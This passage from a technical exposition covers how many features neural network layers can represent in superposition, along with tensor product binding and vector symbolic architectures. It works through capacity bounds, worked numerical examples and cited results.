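d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/q).

The number of dimensions needed is now proportional to k instead of k². The guarantee for every set needs each overlap to be below ε/k because all k overlaps might have the same sign. For a given set and random directions, the signs are mixed, so the sum of the overlaps grows only as √k.

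For 4,096 dimensions, a million features, a margin of 0.5 and a failure chance of 1 percent, the formula allows 26 active features. This is somewhat conservative, since treating the interference as exactly normal raises the limit to about 31. Vompa tested such an estimate on small random layers with 64 to 512 dimensions and up to 4,096 features, running 40,000 trials per setting. The estimate was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

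The total number of features has little effect here too. With a billion features instead of a million, the formula still allows 19 to be active at once.

A failure chance of 1 percent for each set means that, averaged over random choices of the directions, at most 1 percent of all sets fail. There are about 2.5 × 10¹²⁹ sets of 26 features, so about 10¹²⁷ sets could still fail. Someone who knows the directions can easily find one, such as the set with an interference of 1.7.

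Applying the same probability bound to every set brings back the k², because the union bound must then cover all sets of k features as well as all readouts, and the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k ln(m/k). The calculation also shows that the guarantee of four features for random directions is conservative. For k = 5 there are about 2.7 × 10³⁵ ways to choose a readout, five other features and their signs, and each has at most a 3.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ chance of causing an error of 0.5. A random draw of directions therefore has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to guarantee five active features.

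The assumption that strengths don't depend on directions matters most for features that tend to occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions in a trained network. Their interference helps the readout when both are present, as they usually are, but could cause errors with an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". Random directions are a poor model for such features, and the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the formula gives.

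### How exact is the k log m rule?

For on-off features, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated the number of dimensions at which a random code starts to work. Each readout uses the feature's own direction, and all readouts share one threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the transition is at

d ≈ 8k ln m.

In large layers, a slightly higher d makes all million readouts correct with high probability, while a slightly lower d almost certainly causes at least one error. Vompa's formula with ε = 0.5 is 8k ln(2m/q), so its leading constant can't be improved for this kind of readout. For the example layer, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 37 active features.

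A higher threshold works better. Nearly a million inactive features could each be mistaken for active, but only k active ones could be missed, so the largest upward error is usually bigger than the largest downward one. With the best common threshold, the transition moves to

d ≈ k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))²,

which gives about 61 active features and a threshold of about 0.65. These formulas are exact only in the limit of many active features, so 37 and 61 are estimates. They also apply only to on-off features, because an error of 0.6 would be a serious one for a graded strength.

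Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same contrast for on-off features and a ReLU readout with a bias. If the active features are chosen at random, on the order of d/log m can be active at once. If the readout must work for every set, random directions allow only about √(d/log m), while equiangular tight frames, the arrangements that meet the Welch bound exactly, allow about √d. A similar gap exists for overlapping on-off patterns, where the number of units must also grow roughly as k² to rule out ghosts for every set.

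### The three demands in numbers

The table applies these formulas to a list of a million features. The first two columns of figures are for the layer of 4,096 units. The last column gives the number of units needed for 64 active features, as many as the sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o used.

| Readout and directions | Active features, margin 0.5 | Active features, margin 0.1 | Units for 64 active, margin 0.5 |
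|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, every set, random | 4 | 0 | 905,000 |
| Linear, every set, Kerdock | 31 (32 if shrunk) | 6 | 16,384 |
| Linear, a given set with 99 percent probability, random | 26 | 1 | 9,800 |
| Sparse recovery, every set, random | 29 | 29 | 8,400 |
| Sparse recovery, a given set with high probability, random | 246 | 246 | 1,240 |

With random directions, guaranteeing that every set of 64 active features can be read would take 905,000 units, almost one per feature. The Kerdock set needs less than a fiftieth as many. In the example layer, it guarantees that any 31 active features can be read. Random directions allow about as many for a given set if we treat the interference as normally distributed.

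In all three cases with a linear readout, the number of dimensions needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error margin, so cutting the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 takes 25 times as many dimensions. Sparse recovery doesn't need more dimensions for a smaller margin, because it recovers the strengths exactly, though in practice its accuracy depends on how precisely the activity is known. It also requires knowing the directions and repeating the calculation for every activity vector.

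### Nearly parallel directions with separate readouts

Nearly perpendicular feature directions are a convenient way to keep interference low, but linear readout doesn't require them. Interference depends on the products b_i · a_j between readout vectors and feature directions, so the overlap a_i · a_j between two feature directions matters only if the readouts use those same directions.

For example, suppose two features in a plane have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are only 37 degrees apart. The readout vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) recover both strengths exactly, because each has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with the other's.

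Garg and colleagues extended this to more features than dimensions. Start with nearly perpendicular directions c_1, …, c_m and two further directions, a* and b*. Then set

a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*.

With λ = 3, the shared part 3a* makes up most of every feature direction, so any two of them are only about 26 degrees apart. The readout vectors are just as close to one another, yet each is about 84 degrees from its own feature's direction. If a* and b* are perpendicular to each other and to all the c_i, then b_i · a_j = c_i · c_j, so the interference is the same as for the nearly perpendicular directions c_i. This requires two extra dimensions. In Garg and colleagues' version, a* and b* are only nearly perpendicular to the rest, which makes their bound on the interference 16 times as large.

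However, the readouts must be very precise. With 26 features active at strength 1, the shared parts add up to 78 times a*. If a readout vector's inner product with a* were 0.01 instead of 0, the value read out would be off by 0.78. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses this kind of argument to predict where language models make mistakes. If a model's implicit readouts are slightly wrong, the errors should be largest when the active features have highly correlated directions.

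Limiting the lengths of the vectors rules out such arrangements. Garg and colleagues show that if no feature direction or readout vector is longer than 1, then as the error margin approaches zero, each readout vector must line up with its own feature and different features must become perpendicular. In the example with λ = 3, both kinds of vector are about 3.2 long.

### Binary encoding of a single active feature

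Directions also don't need to be nearly perpendicular if only one on-off feature is active at a time. We can number the million features, write each number with 20 binary digits, and use the digits as the signs of 20 coordinates, each of size 1/√20 so that every direction has length 1. If two features' numbers differ in a single digit, their directions have an inner product of 0.9 and are only about 26 degrees apart.

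Even so, a readout along each feature's own direction identifies the active feature without error. Each readout gives 1 when its own feature is active and at most 0.9 when another is, so a threshold of 0.95 separates the two cases. The code uses only 20 units, which meets the counting limit. Keeping all overlaps below 0.5 would take 221 units, according to the formula for random directions.

The code fails as soon as two features are active. In binary, the numbers 1 and 2 end in the digits 01 and 10, while 0 and 3 end in 00 and 11. Features 1 and 2 together produce the same activity as features 0 and 3, so no procedure can tell which pair is present. If features vary in strength, a single readout can be ambiguous even when only one feature is active. A readout of 0.9 could mean that its own feature has strength 0.9 or that a neighbouring one has strength 1, and telling these apart requires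 comparing it with other readouts.

Adding units can gradually make room for more active features. We could number the list again in an unrelated order and add 20 units for the new numbers. Two features whose old numbers differed in one digit would then usually differ in about ten digits of their new numbers. With 204 unrelated numberings, the code would use 4,080 units, and two features would typically overlap by about 1/64, as random directions do.

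## Why does tensor product binding multiply the number of dimensions?

Superposition gives each feature its own direction, so a million pairings of words with positions would take a million unrelated directions. Tensor product binding builds each direction from two smaller vectors, one for the filler (the word) and one for the role (the position), so a thousand filler vectors and a thousand role vectors specify all million bindings. The drawback is that the number of dimensions in the result is the number in the filler vector multiplied by the number in the role vector.

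### Binding and unbinding

Suppose we want to store the string "ab". Its fillers are the letters a and b, and its roles are first place and second place. We choose a vector for each:

a = (1, 2, 0), b = (5, 0, 5), r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.8, 0.6).

To bind a letter to its place, we multiply every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector. This gives a grid of three rows and two columns, written a ⊗ r₁ for the first letter. The string is the sum of its two bindings:

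| | a ⊗ r₁ | b ⊗ r₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 4, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Row 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |

The layer needs six units, one for each entry of the sum. In general, binding fillers of length d_F to roles of length d_R requires d_F × d_R units.

We find the letter in first place by taking the inner product of each row with an unbinding vector, u₁ = (1, −4/3). The rows give 5 − 4 = 1, 2 − 0 = 2 and 4 − 4 = 0, which is exactly a. The unbinding vector for second place, u₂ = (0, 5/3), gives (5, 0, 5), which is b.

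Five units could hold a filler vector and a role vector side by side, but "ab" and "ba" would then produce the same activity, with a + b on the filler units and r₁ + r₂ on the role units. Separate x and y units have the same problem with two dots. With six units, "ba" has the rows (5.8, 0.6), (1.6, 1.2) and (5, 0), which differ from the rows for "ab".

Each of the six units represents a conjunction. If a filler unit stands for "vowel" and a role unit for "near the start", their product unit responds to a vowel near the start. Smolensky distinguishes the number of bindings a network can create at once, which depends on how many sets of filler and role units feed the layer, from the number it can hold, which depends on the vectors.

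### When unbinding is exact

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if the vectors of the filled roles are linearly independent and each role has one filler. Take any role vector r_i. Because it isn't a weighted sum of the others, part of it is perpendicular to all of them. Scaling that part gives a vector u_i with u_i · r_i = 1 and u_i · r_j = 0 for every other role j. Applying u_i to each row of the stored sum gives

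sum over j of f_j (r_j · u_i) = f_i,

so every filler except the right one disappears.

A space of d_R dimensions has at most d_R linearly independent vectors, so exact unbinding is possible for at most d_R roles. With more roles than that, at least one role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If r₃ = r₁ + r₂, for example, putting f in the third role produces the same activity as putting f in both the first and second, so no procedure can distinguish the two cases.

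The proof works for any filler vectors, provided that each role holds only one filler. If a role may hold several fillers at once, or if each binding needs its own linear readout, the filler vectors must be linearly independent too. The layer then needs one dimension per binding, like any other code that has to represent every combination exactly. Under these conditions, the example layer can hold 64 fillers in 64 roles, or 4,096 bindings. A thousand fillers in a thousand roles need a million units.

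At those sizes the tensor product holds no more bindings than a local code with one unit per binding. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky remark in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing* that replacing local role vectors with distributed ones only rotates the role space and saves no units. But every role can be filled at once, with bindings of any strength, without interference and without requiring sparsity. Similar roles can also have similar vectors, so what a later unit learns about one position carries over to neighbouring positions.

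Allowing only one filler per role changes the numbers considerably:

| Use of the example layer | Roles | Fillers to choose from | Bindings active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination of bindings | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| One filler per role, 20 on-off units each | 204 | 1 million | 204 |
| One filler per role, 4 units with six levels each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The second row is the code with separate slots, the special case where each role vector has a single nonzero entry. In the third row, four units with six levels each have 1,296 patterns, enough for a thousand fillers, so 4,000 units can store a filler in each of a thousand roles without error. Identifying a filler then requires comparing its four numbers with a list, because a thousand vectors of length 4 are far from linearly independent.

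### Roles that depend on neighbours

The restriction to one filler per role matters when a layer has to hold several structures at once. If it holds the strings "ab" and "cd", a and c are bound to first place and b and d to second. The strings "ad" and "cb" have the same bindings, so the layer can't distinguish the two pairs. Smolensky describes an alternative in which a role is a context, such as "followed by b". The first pair then binds a to "followed by b" and c to "followed by d", while the second binds a to "followed by d" and c to "followed by b".

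A context is itself a structure, and representing it can take another tensor product. In the 1980s, Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that learned English past tenses. It bound the vowel in "weed" to the role "after w and before d". The role was a tensor product of the vectors for w and d, so the binding had three factors. With sound vectors of length d_F, the binding takes d_F³ units.

Smolensky analyzes Touretzky and Hinton's memory for letter triples as a three-factor product with most of its units missing. If we treat the letter sets for the three positions as three groups of 2,000 units, the full product has 2,000³, or 8 billion, units. The memory keeps only the 2,000 that combine the first unit of each group, the second of each, and so on. Discarding product units is one way to bind while keeping the number of units fixed.

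### The cost of nesting

Sentences and computer programs have parts within parts, which we can draw as a binary tree with a left and a right branch at each junction. Legendre and colleagues represent a tree with left subtree p and right subtree q as

p ⊗ r₀ + q ⊗ r₁,

where r₀ and r₁ are vectors of length 2 for "left" and "right". The subtrees may be trees themselves. The tree with A on the left, and B and C together on the right, becomes

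A ⊗ r₀ + B ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₁ + C ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₁.

Each level of the tree adds a factor of length 2, which doubles the number of units, so symbols d levels down need d_F × 2^d units. Vectors for different depths have different lengths, so each depth has its own group of units. A tree with D levels below its root therefore needs d_F(2^(D+1) − 1) units in total.

The extra dimensions let a network work on whole trees at once. It can extract the left subtree with a single unbinding, and several such steps combine into one matrix. Legendre and colleagues built a network that used one matrix multiplication to turn the parse of an active or passive sentence into a formula for its meaning. It handled noun phrases of any complexity, down to a depth of four. Its fillers had length 3, so a tree took only 93 units. They still warned that representing deeply embedded structure exactly takes substantial resources.

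*Distributed Representation and Parallel Processing of Recursive Structures* (Miyata, Smolensky and Legendre, 1993) uses the same units for all depths. It pads the bindings for shallow positions with copies of a third vector, v, so that every binding has the same number of factors. The vectors r₀, r₁ and v must be linearly independent, so they have three components each, and each level triples the width instead of doubling it.

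| Levels below the root, with fillers of length 64 | Units for the deepest level | Units with separate depths | Units with shared depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,048 | 4,032 | 15,552 |
| 10 | 65,536 | 131,008 | 3.8 million |
| 20 | 67 million | 134 million | 223 billion |

The example layer therefore has room for five levels. The deepest level of a ten-level tree has 1,024 positions, and 65,536 units provide 64 for each. This would not be wasteful if every position in the tree held a symbol, but an eleven-word sentence that always branches to the right also reaches the tenth level and fills only 11 of the tree's 2,047 positions.

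This growth in dimensions has limited working systems. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier network for transforming trees that stored full tensor products. On a dataset of translations between two small programming languages, the trees were so deep that not even one example fitted in memory. The paper's replacement network stores a list of the filled positions and the filler vector at each. On a task that both versions could run, memory use fell from 12.3 to 1.8 gigabytes, mostly because the new version kept only the 1,024 largest nodes of each tree. Accuracy on unfamiliar tree shapes fell from 100 to 95 percent. The list avoids exponential growth because its length depends on how many positions are filled, but this varying length also means that it isn't a pattern on a fixed set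 of units.

### More roles than role dimensions

A layer with 64 slots cannot store a 65th symbol, but a tensor product layer can, with some error in reading the others. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation, meaning that the activity continues to depend on every filler, however many there are, but eventually some different structures produce the same activity.

When the role vectors are not independent, the unbinding vectors no longer exist. Smolensky uses the role vector itself instead. If all role vectors have length 1, the result for role i is

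f_i + sum over the other filled roles j of (r_j · r_i) f_j.

When we retrieve a filler, each of the other fillers adds an error in proportion to the overlap between its role and the role we are reading. Suppose 64 perpendicular roles each have a filler, and we add a filler in a 65th role that overlaps each of them by 1/8. We then retrieve each old filler with an error of 1/8 of the new one, and the new filler with an error of 1/8 of the sum of all the old ones. If the fillers are unrelated vectors of length 1, that sum is about 8 long, so the error in the new filler is about as long as the filler.

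For roles in random directions, Smolensky calculated the average size of one intrusion. The directions at an angle θ to r_i form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, so directions near that angle occur in proportion to sin^(d_R−2) θ. Averaging |cos θ| with these weights gives about

√(2 / (π(d_R − 1))).

With n filled roles there are n − 1 intrusions. Their sizes add up to 1, the strength of the correct filler, when

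n = √(π(d_R − 1)/2) + 1.

For d_R = 64, an average intrusion has size 0.10, and the total reaches 1 at about 11 bindings. Quadrupling d_R to 256 raises that number only to 21. Exact unbinding with 64 independent roles allows 64 bindings, so random roles appear to be much worse.

Smolensky calls the estimate very conservative because it adds the sizes of the intrusions regardless of their signs. Overlaps between random roles are as often negative as positive, so many intrusions cancel. The average squared overlap is 1/d_R, so the error from n − 1 fillers of length 1 has an average squared length of (n − 1)/d_R. This average reaches 1, the squared length of the correct filler, at n = d_R + 1, which is 65 bindings for d_R = 64. By this measure, capacity grows in proportion to d_R instead of its square root.

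An error longer than the filler can be harmless if we only have to recognise the filler from a known list. With 200 bindings and d_R = 100, the error is about 1.4 times as long as the correct filler. But if the fillers have 100 dimensions and point in unrelated directions, the error is spread over all 100 dimensions, and its component along any particular wrong filler is only about 0.14 times the length of a filler.

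In *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme*, Haley and Smolensky (2020) tested this with random fillers of length 100 from lists of 2,000 to 50,000. They unbound every filled role and chose the closest filler on the list. The choice was generally wrong less than 1 percent of the time with fewer than 2d_R bindings. They found about the same ratio for English sentences of up to 50 words, with roles of length 25 and word vectors of length 300.

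With fillers of length 100, the example layer has room for roles of length 40. That allows about 80 bindings, or 40 if unbinding must be exact. The number of possible roles is unlimited. This test is easier than the ones for superposition because the readout is given which roles are filled. The 1 percent error rate also applies to each filler separately, so a structure with 80 bindings could still have an error more than half the time.

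### Repeated fillers and badly chosen ones

Cancellation is weaker when the same filler occurs many times. Haley and Smolensky analysed a structure with filler a in one role and filler b in all the others. When we unbind a's role, every intrusion is a multiple of b, so the error no longer spreads over the filler dimensions. The readout wrongly returns b if the overlaps add up to more than 1. For k other roles, the sum is roughly normal with variance k/d_R, so the probability of this is less than

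e^(−d_R/(2k)) / √(2πd_R/k).

With a 1 percent chance of error, the normal distribution itself gives a limit of about d_R/5.4 roles filled with b. For d_R = 64, the limit is 11, which the conservative formula also gives. But the limit grows in proportion to d_R because the role overlaps still have both signs.

The square-root law applies if someone chooses the fillers to cause an error. If they knew the role vectors, they could put b in every role that overlaps positively with r_i and −b in every role that overlaps negatively. All intrusions would then have the same sign, and their sizes would add up as in Smolensky's calculation.

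Haley and Smolensky also stored parse trees of real English sentences. A tree has too many possible positions to keep a vector for each, so they computed the vectors when needed. They wrote the path to each position as a string of bits and used a cryptographic hash function to turn it into numbers that look random but are the same every time. With fillers of length 150 and roles of length 200 (150 × 200 = 30,000 units), the error stayed below 1 percent for trees of up to about 150 nodes. An exact code would need about 8.6 × 10⁵⁷ units, counting every position in a tree with 29 levels and up to 98 branches at each node, although nearly all of these positions stay empty in any sentence.

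The trees allowed only 0.7 to 1 binding per role dimension, against 2 for random structures. The readout had to determine which positions were filled, and one mistake could make it miss a whole subtree or search one that didn't exist. When Haley and Smolensky supplied the filled positions in a preliminary test, the ratio rose to about 2. They found no further benefit from filler vectors with more than about 150 dimensions. One likely reason is that parse trees repeat a few labels, such as "noun phrase", many times, and the intrusions of a repeated label add up along one direction however many dimensions the fillers have.

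### Nearly perpendicular fillers and roles

Both the fillers and the roles can outnumber their dimensions if they are only nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two bindings follows from multiplying out the entries:

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′).

Let μ_F be the coherence of the filler vectors and μ_R that of the role vectors, all of length 1. Two different bindings can be related in three ways:

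- If they have the same role, r · r′ is 1, and the overlap is f · f′, which can be as large as μ_F.
- If they have the same filler, the overlap is r · r′, which can be as large as μ_R.
- If they differ in both, the overlap is at most μ_F × μ_R, which is no larger than either.

The coherence of the bindings is therefore the larger of μ_F and μ_R. Jokar and Mehrmann (2009) proved this for products of any number of factors in *Sparse representation of solutions of Kronecker product systems*. The Kronecker product is the tensor product applied to whole matrices, and each column of the result is one binding. *Physics-guided Deep Unfolding Network for Enhanced Kronecker Compressive sensing* (2025) bounds the coherence in the same way, starting from the tables of inner products for the two parts. If the fillers overlap more than the roles do, making the roles more nearly perpendicular therefore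 doesn't lower the coherence.

The random packing formula gives e^(dμ²/4) directions in d dimensions at coherence μ. With filler and role vectors of length 1,000 and a coherence of 0.2, there are e^10, or about 22,000, fillers and as many roles. They form about 5 × 10⁸ bindings in a million dimensions, whereas a million dimensions without product structure have room for e^10,000 directions at the same coherence. The gap arises because pairing fillers with roles adds their exponents, so the exponent for bindings grows with d_F + d_R, while the number of units is d_F × d_R. Nearly all directions in the larger space are not products, since 2,000 numbers determine a product but an arbitrary direction needs a million numbers to specify.

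The example layer can use the Kerdock construction for both fillers and roles. In 64 dimensions, it gives 2,112 directions with overlaps of at most 1/8, so pairing every filler with every role gives about 4.5 million bindings in 4,096 dimensions. The coherence of these bindings is 1/8, eight times that of the 8.4 million Kerdock directions without product structure. For a thousand fillers and a thousand roles of length 64, the Welch bound rules out a binding coherence below 0.121.

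With a linear readout and an error margin of 0.5, a coherence of 1/8 guarantees that any three active bindings can be read correctly, or any four if we shrink the readout vectors slightly. No linear readout can guarantee this for five, because the thousand bindings of one filler to the different roles occupy only 64 dimensions. The argument that limits a million features in 4,096 dimensions to 32 active at once also limits a thousand features in 64 dimensions to four. A word that repeats a letter can therefore be enough to cause an error.

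Structures in which no filler or role occurs twice do much better. Only about 0.2 percent of the other bindings share a filler or a role with a given one, and the rest overlap with it by at most 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, as in the code without product structure. With k active bindings, the worst case for the readout is an absent binding that combines the filler of one active binding with the role of another. It overlaps with each of those two by up to 1/8 and with the other k − 2 by up to 1/64, so the interference stays below 0.5 for k up to 17.

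The large overlaps disappear if no filler or role appears in more than one feature. *On the Restricted Isometry of the Columnwise Khatri-Rao Product* (2017) studies this arrangement, which pairs the first filler with the first role, the second with the second, and so on. Any two features then differ in both filler and role, so their coherence is at most μ_F × μ_R. But 2,112 fillers and 2,112 roles provide only 2,112 such features, fewer than the layer has units.

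### Sparse recovery of bindings

Engineers use product codes to compress images and other multidimensional data (Duarte and Baraniuk, 2011, *Kronecker compressive sensing*). Results from this field show how far a nonlinear readout can help.

The spark of a set of vectors is the size of its smallest linearly dependent subset. Jokar and Mehrmann proved that if both the fillers and the roles outnumber their dimensions, the spark of the bindings is the smaller of the two sparks. It can't be larger, because binding a dependent set of fillers to a single role produces dependent bindings. In 64 dimensions any 65 fillers are dependent, so the spark is at most 65, and two different sets of 33 bindings can produce the same activity. A product code with long lists of fillers and roles in the example layer can therefore guarantee recovery of at most 32 active bindings, even with unlimited computing power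 and perfectly known activity. For random directions without product structure, the corresponding limit is 2,048.

Restricted isometry, the usual condition for efficient recovery, has a similar limitation. Jokar and Mehrmann showed that its constant δ for the bindings is at least as large as the constant for the fillers and the constant for the roles. The condition can hold for every set of k bindings only if the fillers and the roles each satisfy it for k. Each then needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of fillers or roles, respectively. The product of the two widths therefore grows at least as fast as k², while random directions without product structure need only a constant times k log(m/k) dimensions.

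These limits come from sets that crowd many bindings into one role or repeat one filler in many roles. He and Joseph (2024), in *A Hierarchical View of Structured Sparsity in Kronecker Compressive Sensing*, distinguish three patterns of activity. In terms of bindings, the active ones may be anywhere, or they may be confined to a few roles with a few fillers in each, or every filled role may have the same set of fillers. The second pattern, called hierarchical sparsity, avoids the worst crowding. Suppose at most s roles are filled, with at most t fillers in each. We can think of the code as first replacing the fillers by their vectors and then doing the same for the roles. The first step changes the squared length by a fraction of at most δ_F and the second by at most δ_R, so the total change is at most

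δ_F + δ_R + δ_F δ_R.

The filler code has to satisfy restricted isometry only for t fillers and the role code only for s roles, though s × t bindings may be active. *Hierarchical restricted isometry property for Kronecker product measurements* (2018) studies this weaker condition.

Perpendicular roles are the most favourable case. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) notes that if one part of a product is a full set of perpendicular vectors, the constant for the product equals that of the other part. Unbinding then separates the roles exactly, and sparse recovery can treat each role on its own. In the example layer, each of 64 perpendicular roles could hold a few fillers from a list of a thousand. By the rule of 2k ln(m/k) + 1.25k dimensions for a given set, 64 dimensions are enough for five fillers, although the rule is only rough in such a small space. This gives 320 active bindings out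 of 64,000, compared with about 350 by the same rule for 64,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The product structure therefore reduces capacity only slightly if the active bindings are spread evenly over the roles, but a sixth filler in any one role exceeds the rule's limit.

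## Can bindings be stored without multiplying dimensions?

The tensor product of two vectors with 4,096 entries each has about 16.8 million entries. We can reduce it to 4,096 entries by keeping only some of them or by adding them in groups. Unbinding then gives only an approximate filler, which we identify by comparing it with known fillers. Systems that work this way are called vector symbolic architectures. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) describes them as collapsing the tensor product back into the original space, which gives up exactness to keep the size fixed.

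### Keeping only the diagonal

Touretzky and Hinton's memory for letter triples stores bindings without multiplying dimensions. Smolensky's three-factor product of three groups of 2,000 units has 8 billion units. The memory keeps only the 2,000 on the diagonal, each of which combines the units with the same number in all three groups. A triple switches on about 1.4 percent of these, the same share as in the full product, because the sets of letters that units respond to are random and the diagonal is therefore a fair sample.

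The same reduction works for vectors whose entries are random signs, +1 or −1. The diagonal of f ⊗ r is the elementwise product f ∘ r, which multiplies matching entries of f and r. For two bindings with different fillers and different roles, the overlap in the full product is an average over d² entries and is typically about 1/d. On the diagonal, it is an average over only d entries, so it is typically about 1/√d. With d = 4,096, the diagonal keeps one unit in 4,096, and the typical overlap rises from 1/4,096 to 1/64.

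### Elementwise multiplication

To store the string "ab" in eight units, we give each letter and each place a vector of eight signs and add the two bindings:

| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| a | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1 |
| r₁ | 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| b | 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1 |
| r₂ | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| a ∘ r₁ | 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 |
| b ∘ r₂ | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 |
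| Sum | 2, −2, −2, 2, 0, −2, 0, −2 |
| Sum ∘ r₁ | 2, −2, −2, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 |

Multiplying by r₁ a second time undoes the first binding exactly, because every sign times itself is 1. The last row is therefore a plus the noise term b ∘ r₂ ∘ r₁. To identify the letter, we take the inner product of the last row with each known letter and divide by 8. The letter a scores 1.5 and b scores 0, so the lookup correctly returns a. Without the noise, a would have scored 1.

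### Circular convolution

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, used all the entries of the tensor product instead of a sample. Suppose the filler is (1, 3, −2) and the role is (2, 1, 0). Their tensor product is

| | Role entry 2 | Role entry 1 | Role entry 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler entry 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler entry 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Filler entry −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Circular convolution adds the entries along the diagonals from top right to bottom left, wrapping round at the edges. The three sums are 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, 1 + 6 + 0 = 7 and 0 + 3 − 4 = −1, so the binding is (0, 7, −1).

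To recover the filler, we take the inner product of the binding with the role and with its shifted copies, (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). This operation, circular correlation, gives 7, 13 and −2. Dividing by 5, the squared length of the role, gives (1.4, 2.6, −0.4). This is a distorted version of the filler, (1, 3, −2), because the role overlaps with its own shifted copies. The overlap adds to each entry of the filler 0.4 times the sum of the other two.

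Some roles have no such overlap. The role (2, 2, −1) is perpendicular to its shifted copies, so the same procedure returns (1, 3, −2) exactly. Plate calls such vectors unitary when their length is 1. Most other vectors also have an exact inverse, but using it amplifies the noise from any other bindings in the sum.

In a wide layer with random vectors, the distortion is small. Plate calculated that the pair we are reading adds about 2/d to the variance of a wrong filler's score, and each of the other pairs adds 1/d, so with k pairs the variance is about (k + 1)/d. For elementwise multiplication of signs, it is k/d.

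### Why the width grows only with a logarithm

Let the m_F fillers and m_R roles be independent random sign vectors. The overlap of two bindings is the average of f_i r_i f′_i r′_i over the d coordinates. If both the fillers and the roles differ, each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the bindings share a filler, its signs cancel and leave r_i r′_i, which is also equally likely to be +1 or −1. The same holds if they share a role.

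Any two bindings therefore overlap like two random directions, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound of 2e^(−dμ²/2) on the chance that their overlap reaches μ. There are m_F × m_R bindings, so the union bound over all pairs gives a sufficient width of

d = (4/μ²)(ln m_F + ln m_R).

In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) prove a more general version in which the filler entries need not be signs.

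For a million fillers, a million roles and a coherence of 0.1, the formula gives 11,052 units. A tensor product would need 30.5 million units, because the fillers and the roles would each need vectors of 5,526 entries by the same method.

With elementwise multiplication, the million bindings of a thousand fillers with a thousand roles fit in 4,096 units at a coherence of about 0.116, the same as a million random directions. A tensor product of 64-entry fillers and roles also has 4,096 units, but its coherence can't be below 0.121. Bindings that share a filler or a role typically overlap by 1/8 in the tensor product, but by only about 1/64 with elementwise multiplication, where the fillers and roles are themselves 4,096 entries long.

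For bindings that share neither a role nor a filler, the two methods are equally noisy. In the 64-by-64 tensor product, the role and filler overlaps are each about 1/8, so their product is again about 1/64. The noise from unrelated bindings therefore depends on the total number of units, and compression doesn't reduce it.

Fixed width matters most for nested structures. A symbol ten levels down in a tree can be bound to ten role vectors in turn and still occupy 4,096 units. The deepest level alone takes 65,536 units in a tensor product with fillers of length 64. An eleven-word sentence that always branches to the right becomes a sum of eleven terms. Plate found that the number of terms a vector can hold grows almost in proportion to its width, and that depth reduces this number only slightly.

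### When bindings depend on one another

The million bindings come from only 2,000 random vectors, so they can't all be independent. The elementwise product of f ∘ r, f′ ∘ r and f ∘ r′ is f′ ∘ r′, so any three of these four bindings determine the fourth. This dependence doesn't affect the coherence bound, which involves only pairs of bindings, but it can matter when many bindings are active.

If each role has at most one filler, the active bindings are independent, because each contains a different random role vector. The results for random directions then apply unchanged, even if a filler occurs in several roles.

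Large errors become more likely when several roles share the same set of fillers. Suppose five fillers are each bound to all of the same five roles. At any one unit, the 25 bindings add up to the sum of the five filler signs times the sum of the five role signs. This product reaches its maximum size of 25 in about one unit in 256, compared with one in 16.8 million for 25 independent vectors. The variance is 25 in both cases, and a readout averages over all 4,096 units, so the interference in the example layer is still close to normally distributed.

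Other failures come from the algebra, so a wider layer doesn't fix them. A sign vector bound to itself gives all ones, whichever symbol it stands for. Elementwise multiplication and circular convolution also give the same result in either order, so "the agent of the object" and "the object of the agent" have the same role vector. Plate avoids this by rearranging the entries of the two vectors in different ways before binding them.

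Similar fillers also cause errors, because binding them to the same role leaves them just as similar. Plate built each person's vector from shared features plus a random vector, and stored "Mark ate the fish" in 512 units. When he extracted the eater, Mark scored 0.62, but John scored 0.47 and Paul 0.41, although neither was in the sentence. He calculated that randomly chosen vectors would give the right answer with probability at least 0.996 if there were three other people, and 0.984 if there were 100.

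But vectors can have low coherence without being independent. *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2024) finds that vectors from a linear code, in which some vectors are combinations of others, have no less capacity by this measure than independent vectors.

### Proved capacity bounds

In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) proved what layer width is sufficient for several tasks when the layer uses random sign vectors. Their bounds hold up to a constant factor and allow a failure probability q over the random choice of vectors.

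For plain sums, the task is to count the symbols that two sets have in common. If the product of the sets' sizes is at most N, a width proportional to N log(M/q) is enough to get the exact count in M such comparisons. Checking a set of k symbols against each of m listed symbols takes m comparisons with N = k, so a width proportional to k log(m/q) is enough. When both sets have k symbols, N is k², so the sufficient width grows as k².

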